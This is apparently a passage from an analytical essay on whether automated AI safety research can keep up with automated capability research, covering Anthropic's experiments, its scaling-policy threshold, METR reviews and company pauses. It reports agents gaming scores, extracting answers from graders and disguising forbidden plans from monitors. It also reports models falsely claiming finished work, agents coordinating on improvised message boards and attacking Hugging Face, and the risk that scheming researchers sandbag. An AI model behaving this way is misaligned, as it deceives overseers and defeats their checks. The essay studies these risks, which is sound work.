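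Lermen argues that capability research has far more good measures of progress than safety research. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, the best score rose from around 20 percent in 2024 to more than 85 percent by early 2026. Safety researchers want qualities such as honesty and not seeking power, which are hard even to define. Scores for these qualities are also easier to fake, because a misaligned model can behave well whenever it recognises a test, whereas a model can't fake a correct answer to a problem it can't solve. Lermen cites research on openly available models in which the ability to recognise tests grew predictably with model size. Safety scores may therefore be least reliable for the strongest systems.

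Capability scores also have problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that most had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Carlsmith adds that models already cheat on the kind of coding task that capability research depends on. Difficulty judging AI's work would therefore slow both safety and capability research. Companies have strong commercial reasons to overcome this difficulty, since they also want AI to design products and find cancer treatments.

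Experience from automating other fields may come too late to help safety research. A company might automate capability research long before it automates biology or business strategy, and use up most of the available time before anyone has learned to judge the harder kinds of work. Mistakes in judging safety research could also do far more harm than mistakes in judging a product design.

Much safety research is ordinary engineering and experiment, which people have judged well in the past. AI systems already grade answers during training, label the features that researchers find inside models, and search transcripts for signs of deception. Safety researchers use the same programming tools as capability researchers, so this part of their work could speed up about as much. Chan and colleagues note that automated researchers have found better solutions than human experts to one well-defined safety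 problem.

The case that safety research would lag is much stronger for questions that only argument can settle. Lermen's examples include what it means for a system to be aligned and what it should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions. Humans have a weak record of resolving such questions. Carlsmith points out that safety researchers disagree even about which existing work in their field is good, so it is unclear whose standard an automated researcher should meet. The field is also young, with few examples to train on and few experts to give feedback.

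Conceptual safety research doesn't have to wait for experiments, so AI could produce it very quickly. Carlsmith already finds leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Deciding which arguments are right would take longer.

Researchers also disagree about how much of this conceptual work is necessary. According to Carlsmith, some think it is almost the only safety research that matters, and others think it hardly matters. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will require a good deal of it, but is cautiously optimistic that developers can first build trustworthy automated researchers without major conceptual advances. In the example, if 30 percent of safety work were conceptual and people still had to do it, safety research would speed up about threefold. If that share were 5 percent, safety research would keep pace with capability research.

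### Work that has to happen in order

Some research can't go faster with more researchers, because each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *A note about differential technological development* that safety research contains a lot of this serial work. In his simplified model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 researcher-years:

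- 900 of them consist of five-year pieces that many people can do side by side.
- The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people help.

Soares models safety research as two kinds of work, one that can be divided among many people and one that must be done in sequence. In his model, if advanced AI is 26 years away, work that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time for the sequential part. Success then becomes impossible, even if the same work also completes all 900 years of the divisible part. Soares uses the model to argue against researchers who justify capability work by saying that it helps safety more. He thinks many people could study an AI system's behaviour at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds takes a long series of steps.

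The model describes human researchers. A million AI copies thinking at human speed would still need 25 years for the longest pieces of work, but copies thinking 30 times as fast, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume in their forecast, would need only ten months. For this kind of work, a company should use its chips to run faster copies rather than more of them. But faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments or the time people need to understand a new idea well enough to trust it.

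One of several objections readers raised to Soares was that his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody has worked out what to build, and that large numbers of engineers could help once someone does. Another reader asked whether capability research also includes work that must be done in sequence. If it does, safety research would lag less than Soares's model suggests.

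In a further reply, a commenter questioned whether people need a complete theory. A rough craft that works on today's systems might be enough if people could use those systems to develop a craft for the next ones before anyone builds them. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". It would probably require companies to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

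Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that serial steps limit every kind of research. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but the steps within each experiment still have to happen in order. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because a new copy already knows what the others know and doesn't need years of training. But copies share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

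Trammell doesn't compare safety research with capability research, and he says that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can be split into parallel tasks. The delays probably differ between the two fields. A capability project that ends in a three-month training run involves a long, unavoidable wait, while many safety experiments use a model that already exists. Serial steps could therefore slow capability research more than practical safety research. Safety research would lose this advantage if the problem lay in initial training. Carlsmith notes that if ordinary training produced systems that secretly schemed against people, researchers might have to repeat that training in many different ways, at great expense.

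### Studying failures that haven't happened yet

Nobody can observe how a superhuman system fails until someone has built one, and by then experimenting on it might be too dangerous. Carlsmith considers the fear that such a system could take over as soon as it existed, before anyone could study it. He replies that a system would be much easier to confine if people only examined its internal workings and didn't put it to use. That would help only a company that knew in advance which system to handle this way.

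Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems in the meantime, and more capable models are often better test subjects. Ideas about deceptive AI and about supervising systems stronger than their supervisors were once mostly theory, but researchers can test many of these ideas now that models are more capable. One reply to Soares gives an older example from image recognition. People couldn't make sense of the features in small networks trained on handwritten digits, but they could interpret most of those in much larger networks trained on photographs. Some safety research has to wait for capability research, and can then go faster. The trend can also reverse, as it did when GPT-6 Astra proved harder to monitor than its predecessor.

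Safety research can keep up for longer if its methods carry over from one AI generation to the next. Suppose the safety work for each doubling of software quality used to take 4.5 months, and AI makes it three times as fast. It then takes 1.5 months, about as long as the fifth doubling in Chan and colleagues' accelerating example. Later doublings are shorter, so safety work falls behind. If half of the work carries over, safety research keeps up for two more doublings. For it to keep up throughout the acceleration, the amount of new work would have to shrink by about a quarter with each doubling.

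Safety research could speed up as much as capability research if better software mostly reduced the compute needed for existing abilities, because the old tests would still apply. This is less likely if each generation brings new abilities or a new design.

### Staff and computing

Even excellent automated safety researchers would achieve little if companies gave them few resources. Carlsmith warns that automated safety research could fail because it gets too little computing power, staff, money or attention from leaders, and calls these practical problems extremely serious.

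Outsiders can't tell how companies divide their resources between capability and safety research. The companies hold most of the data on automated research, and Chan and colleagues describe the companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. METR's assessment of Anthropic might have provided a figure for computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part. The number of people working on each kind of research will also become a less useful measure. As AI does more of the work, the pace of each will depend increasingly on how much computing power the company gives it, according to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt.

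A company could close much of the gap by moving resources to safety research. Suppose 10 percent of its researchers work on safety and, as before, capability research speeds up about 10 times and safety research about 3 times. If doubling a team doubles its output, raising the safety share to 28 percent would make both kinds of research run at about eight times their original speed, with capability research about a fifth slower than it would be without the move. If doubling a team adds only about 40 percent to its output, the safety share would have to reach 57 percent to equalize the two, and both would run at about seven times their original speed.

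AI labour is easier to reassign than human labour. A specialist in training efficiency may need years to become a good safety researcher, but a company can reassign thousands of copies of a model at once, provided it has prepared the tools and tests they need. The company might therefore keep most of its AI labour on capability research for now and move it to safety research at the critical time.

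Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" for redirecting AI labour to safety research, when AI systems are capable enough to transform that research but can't yet overpower people, given the precautions in place. Redirecting labour earlier would accomplish less, and waiting longer would mean relying on systems that might be able to take control. Carlsmith isn't sure that such a period will exist, or that it will last long. The same systems would also be at their most valuable for capability research then, so a company would be most tempted to postpone the move. He accepts that people have good reason to doubt anyone who plans to race towards dangerous capabilities and slow down only at the last moment.

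### Speeding up protective work first

Companies and outside researchers could start speeding up safety research before a fast capability transition begins. *Differential technological development* means speeding up technologies that make people safer and slowing down dangerous ones. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to AI by asking how to make protective uses of AI available sooner.

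Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting the data that automated safety researchers would need, including working notes and conversations as well as finished papers. Better tests would give models something to learn from and developers something to aim for. People could also build software that helps a model do a particular job, or persuade company leaders to set aside computing power for safety early. People can often do this work without anyone else's agreement, they point out, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes consensus. They think that roughly 30 percent of the people who work on existential risks should already be focusing on this work.

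The time such efforts could save depends on what the market would do anyway. Forethought estimates that outsiders might bring forward an obviously profitable application by only weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. Small gains can matter when progress is fast. In the example where safety work finished two months late, if better data and tests had raised its automated share from 70 to 85 percent, the work would have taken 4.6 months instead of eight and finished more than a month before the dangerous capability arrived.

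Safety work can also speed up capability research. Methods for supervising AI on difficult tasks, for instance, also help developers train more useful models. Soares thinks that in most such cases the lost time does more harm than the safety work does good. One of his readers asked for numbers, arguing that a single project's effect on the timetable is often small compared with its other effects. In the example, the better data and tests would still be worthwhile if they brought the dangerous capability forward by a month, but if they brought it forward by six weeks, the safety work would again finish too late.

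## What automated safety research has achieved, and the plan to rely on it

The most ambitious way to speed up safety research is to have AI systems do most of it. A company would build a system about as good at safety research as the best human researchers, and people would check it while they can still judge its work. The company would then run many copies and have them work out how to align stronger systems. People would have to align only the first system themselves.

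Jan Leike, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 of a "minimum viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI that could help with alignment research. He took the phrase from the software industry, where it means the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Carlsmith, who borrows the term, argues that anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could also build such a helper, and that the helper might make a safe superintelligence possible for people who couldn't build one on their own. People could examine the helper's research as it progressed and step in when they found a problem.

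### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI said its existing methods relied on people judging a model's behaviour, which they wouldn't be able to do reliably for systems much smarter than themselves.

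The team published its first research paper that December (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models*, 2023). It studied whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, with the weak model standing in for human supervisors.

The programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said on leaving that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The programme ended too early to provide much evidence about whether the plan is technically possible, but it is better evidence for Carlsmith's worry that automated safety research could fail for lack of resources. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-authored an experiment that gave the weak-supervisor problem to AI researchers.

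### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model on labels from a weak one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A small model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and a model with about eight times as many parameters learned from those labels. The agents tried to get the larger model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

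The score, called the performance gap recovered, is

(student's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − teacher's result)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75 percent closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, the researchers' best method would get the student to 64.6 percent and the agents' best to 79.4 percent. Lermen cites the experiment as a case of thousands of agents working in parallel, but Wen and colleagues mention thousands only as a future possibility.

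Each agent could propose ideas, run experiments and share results and code with the others. The agents did much better when each started from a different, loosely worded suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored nearly three times as high as the people. They did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small experiment first to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

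The comparison with people is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect let the agents practice on the final test, so the 0.97 may be too high.

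The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On programming problems, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
- Some agents trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting conditions and kept the luckiest result.
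- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system. They changed one prediction, left the rest alone and watched whether the score rose.

The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Testing the methods in other settings is a more reliable way to judge them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the programming score of the methods people developed. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.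 Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested this way.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly to Claude, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data the agents start with. The experiment therefore shows that agents are very good at finding ways to raise a score on a safety problem, but it is much weaker evidence that they can find methods a company could use on its strongest models.

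### Ten known failures

Other researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme have applied agents to faults that companies already test for. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported an agent that reduced a model's flattery, political bias and vulnerability to one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals). In August, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, power seeking and revealing private information.

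For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the outcome on three to five public tests.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 percent. The agents therefore had to improve on every test, which mattered because what they found when working on only one did not carry over to others.

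The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and most of these methods also did better in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure.

The methods may have weakened the models' other abilities. Anthropic says they didn't, but the check typically rejected a method only if the loss exceeded about 11 to 13 points, so it would have missed smaller losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability stayed the same.

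To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while six people's ideas closed an average of 20 percent. However, Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best of those six.

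Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents repeatedly tried their ideas, saw the scores and improved them, which the people couldn't do. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who learned that a promising method had narrowly failed the check might have fixed it in an afternoon.

The agents' results also benefit from luck, because each is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the methods' true quality. Anthropic concludes that agents could find many promising methods for people to refine. That would be useful even if the agents were no better than people, because running an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

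The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents copied the format of a test into their training data, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitors. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported as the best involved cheating. But the monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have had the same blind spots, and they relied partly on the agents writing down what they intended.

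The final experiment came closest to the plan. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after its full safety training, closed 72 percent. However, the 65 percent was measured on the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

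All of these experiments come from one company's programme, and two researchers worked on both of the larger ones. Anthropic has released the code for both, so other groups can repeat them. Repeating them on a company's strongest model, with tests the agents' designers did not choose, would be especially informative.

### What a good score leaves out

In both of the larger experiments, people chose a target that a program could measure, and the agents found ways to reach it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the hardest parts of safety research have no such target. They think automated research could convince a company that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

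The first missing part is choosing what to measure. People decided that the ten failures mattered and selected the tests for them. If a failure is too rare or too new to have a test, the agents have no score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the measures themselves, and any flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

Researchers also have to notice when a measure is wrong. The agent that always chose the most common answer scored well without solving the problem of weak supervision. Methods of this kind even passed a test on harder or unfamiliar problems, so people had to look at how the methods worked to find the flaw.

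The experiments also depended little on the agents' honesty, because a separate program produced the scores. In research without a score, people have to rely more on the researcher's account. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent.

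Human researchers also make mistakes and exaggerate, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people would find AI researchers' errors harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. One of their examples is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

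Someone eventually has to combine all the research into a judgement of whether the next system is safe, and that judgement can be wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new system is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden aim. Each of ten papers then doubles the odds that the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

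Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore worthless. The chance of scheming is then

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the papers. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, and a thousand more papers from the same copies would barely reduce the 5 percent.

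### Checking the work and the worker

Carlsmith is more hopeful about checking automated research. He points out that people can examine the research itself, the process that produced it, or both. His example is a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligent suspect.

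People can check the research by reading it as they would read a colleague's work. AI systems can help by dividing a hard question into easier ones or by debating it in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this works for arbitrarily hard questions. A large group of people with no training in physics probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however well AI systems divided it up. But the plan's first step only requires people to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence's work.

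People can check the process by studying how an AI system behaves on tasks they can judge and using this to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. For example, they could train a system on easy physics problems and see whether it also does well on harder ones. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to check. They could also examine its internal workings for signs of deception.

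Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because AI systems could help test these methods of checking. Automated researchers could plant subtle errors in arguments and measure whether a debate helps people find them. They could also withhold recent scientific results from a model and see whether non-experts can use the model to reach the same results. If the methods worked, people could use them to judge conceptual research that experiments can't settle.

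Bowkis and colleagues favour similar experiments but see gaps in both approaches. A system might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and still be poor at designing a new one. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, a system trained on them will learn the same errors. Dividing a question into parts still leaves some parts that require difficult judgement, and no existing method is good at combining the answers when their uncertainties are correlated. Carlsmith's proposed experiments could show how serious these gaps are for human-level research, but they would provide less evidence about research that no person could do.

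Scheming makes all of this harder, because an AI researcher that is scheming could behave well on the tasks people can check and badly on the others, or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith gives three ways of dealing with this: scheming may not arise in the systems a company wants to use, developers may detect or prevent it, or they may get good work out of a system that is scheming. He considers the last option quite frightening, because people would then depend mostly on their ability to judge the research itself.

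### Is a capable enough helper already dangerous?

A common objection is that the plan is circular, because people would have to align an AI helper before they could safely use it to help align a superintelligence. To do that work, the helper would have to understand how AI systems acquire their aims, anticipate how a stronger system might deceive people, and find weaknesses in the defences against it. The same knowledge would help the helper deceive its own overseers.

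Carlsmith replies that the first AI helper needs only to match the best human researchers, not to be a superintelligence. Building one may not take major conceptual advances, just as people could build an AI that does physics without first doing most of the physics themselves. He also expects any AI capable of taking control to be capable of excellent safety research. If so, useful helpers should arrive no later than dangerous AIs, though perhaps not much earlier.

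The experiments support part of this reply, because Claude did useful safety research in 2026 without being able to overpower anyone. But it worked on problems with clear scores, and the objection is strongest for problems without them. The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that a helper could do serious damage well before it could solve the whole problem.

Another reply is that no single system has to solve the whole problem. A helper with a modest advantage over people could align a slightly stronger successor, which could then align the next. Bowkis and colleagues set out what this would require:

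1. The first system must not be scheming, because it could otherwise sabotage everything that follows.
2. Each successor must be only slightly more capable, so that the current system and its human colleagues can do the research needed to align it.
3. The safety assessment must be accurate about the successor's aims. If the successor will do safety research too, people must also be able to judge its work well enough to assess the system after it.

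The company must also be willing to stop. If its researchers can't find a way to align the next system and realize that they can't, the failure is safe as long as nobody deploys the system.

Small steps help only if they are much safer than large ones. Suppose a single jump from today's systems to superintelligence has a 64 percent chance of an undetected failure, and the risk of a step shrinks with the square of its size. If the company takes eight equal steps instead, each has a 1 percent risk, and the total is about 8 percent. But if every step also carries a 5 percent risk that doesn't depend on its size, perhaps because reviewers are in a hurry, the total is about 39 percent for eight steps and 58 percent for sixteen. The plan therefore requires each assessment to be very reliable as well as each step to be small.

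A fast transition makes both harder. Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8 were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 19 points a year, so a two-point gain takes five or six weeks. At ten times the pace, it would take less than four days. Sonnet 5's 60 hours of work would still fit in that time, but people would have little more than a day left to decide whether to trust the result.

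## Slowing the loop through thresholds, pauses and outside inspection

Besides making their checks faster, people can slow the loop so that the checks have time to finish. To do this, a company has to measure its own pace and decide in advance what pace calls for action, what the action is, who can order it and what must be true before work resumes. Otherwise, staff will have to make these decisions when a successor is half built and competitors are gaining on them.

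Even with a good measure, the warning comes late. Suppose a company tracks its average pace over the past 12 months and has promised to act when that average is twice the old pace. If the pace suddenly rises to p times its old level and stays there, the average takes 12/(p − 1) months to double.

| New pace | Time until the average shows a doubling | Progress made by then, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
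| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 18 months |
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.3 months | 13 months |

However large the jump, the company makes more than a year's worth of progress at the old pace before the alarm goes off. A three-month average would set it off in a quarter of the time. But a company may finish only one or two models in three months, so a single unusually good one could cause a false alarm.

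### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic tries to avoid this delay by counting progress it expects as well as progress it has seen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

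- Anthropic must "observe or expect" what it calls "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- The pace must be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing or a general rise in productivity.
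- Continuing the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A company at double the pace would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers found that the previous wording could refer to either progress or productivity.

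The comparison with the fastest earlier period makes this test stricter than METR's headline figure of 1.9, which uses an average earlier pace.

A threshold of exactly 2 also requires more precision than anyone has. METR's interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If later intervals kept the same proportions, a company that waited until the whole interval lay above 2 would act at a central estimate of about 2.5, while one that acted as soon as the interval reached 2 would act at about 1.4. The second company would act earlier but have more false alarms.

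Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development work, and have AI search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published principles;
- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by looking inside the model and by having testers try to fool its own auditing methods;
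- find ways round its misuse safeguards better than all the participants in its bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding weaknesses) do together;
- publish its progress in risk reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

None of these measures is a pause. The second would help most with oversight because it addresses the observing step, though AI would still do most of the reading. Anthropic completed the bug-bounty goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That goal concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so meeting it does little to help staff supervise automated research.

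Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even its most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends a similar argument that the models don't have dangerous goals, one that allows for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic won't commit to meeting these standards alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

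That is a retreat from the earlier policy, in which Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account of the change, says it will probably upset some people. It also notes that Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but the threshold doesn't require it to.

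### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before it sold shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same passage in the company's stock filings. Together with Anthropic's other statements, these versions show how quickly its position changed.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Anthropic's position |
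|---|---|---|
| February | Policy page | Claude Opus 4.6 is below an earlier version of the threshold, but ruling this out is getting harder and more subjective |
| August | Risk report | AI progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Stock filing | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
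| 9 November | Report on the new model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. Anthropic said in the second amendment that it had based its decision on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current models.

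Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements lag, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A public threshold is less useful as a warning if people have to read an amended prospectus to learn that a company has crossed it.

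Some people thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying so, based on METR's assessment and her own reading of the policy.

Meeting the threshold did not by itself change how Anthropic develops AI. The company told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in the previous version of the filing, the company said it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Anthropic was considering policy changes that would keep people in control of that work.

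### METR's reviews of the risk reports

A company that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has reasons to judge leniently. METR has reviewed the section on automated research in two of Anthropic's risk reports and found serious weaknesses in the published case both times.

The first review, in May 2026, covered Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully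 automating it.

The second review, in November, concerned the August report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy to distinguish between models. METR had access to the unredacted report. According to Zinner, it calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

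A reader of the public report would have learned only that the factor was below 2, which could mean 1.1 or 1.97. An outside reviewer with access to the figures could tell people how close it was to 2.

However, each review appeared about three months after the report it examined. In that time, Anthropic would make six months of ordinary progress at double the old pace, and two and a half years' worth at ten times the old pace. Reviewers who work inside the company could shorten the delay, because they wouldn't have to wait for a report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access much like an employee's.

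Access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything, and someone still has to ask for their help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can request an external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

### Stopping in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused some cybersecurity tests in early July, shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off building its next model (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

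| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Heavy agent activity caused an outage | No incident; the company wanted more time for safeguards |
| Delay before stopping | At least a month after the models began using improvised message boards | None to measure |
| Scope | Some tests | The initial training of the next model |
| Length | A few days at most | At least six weeks |
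| Condition for restarting | A fix for the vulnerability OpenAI had found | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |
| What followed | Agents set up a new message board the next day and attacked Hugging Face within four days | Staff moved to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues in internal systems |

OpenAI stopped the tests easily, but it made a mistake by restarting them after closing the route the agents had used, without finding out why they were looking for one. People can use a pause to correct a problem only if they understand it, so they should have to show that understanding before restarting. For example, OpenAI could have run a few agents under close watch and checked whether they still tried to reach one another.

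Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company can give up some speed when there is no emergency. The company had recently sold shares to the public, so it was also answering to investors. It also delayed full internal use of a frontier model and paused general release of new ones. The 18,000 repairs suggest the time was useful, though the number doesn't measure how serious the faults were.

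But putting off a training run is easier than abandoning one that has already used months of computing, and researchers can go on using existing models during the delay. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would have given up only about two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic alone decides in January whether it has met its own condition. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied.

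### A speed limit on the loop

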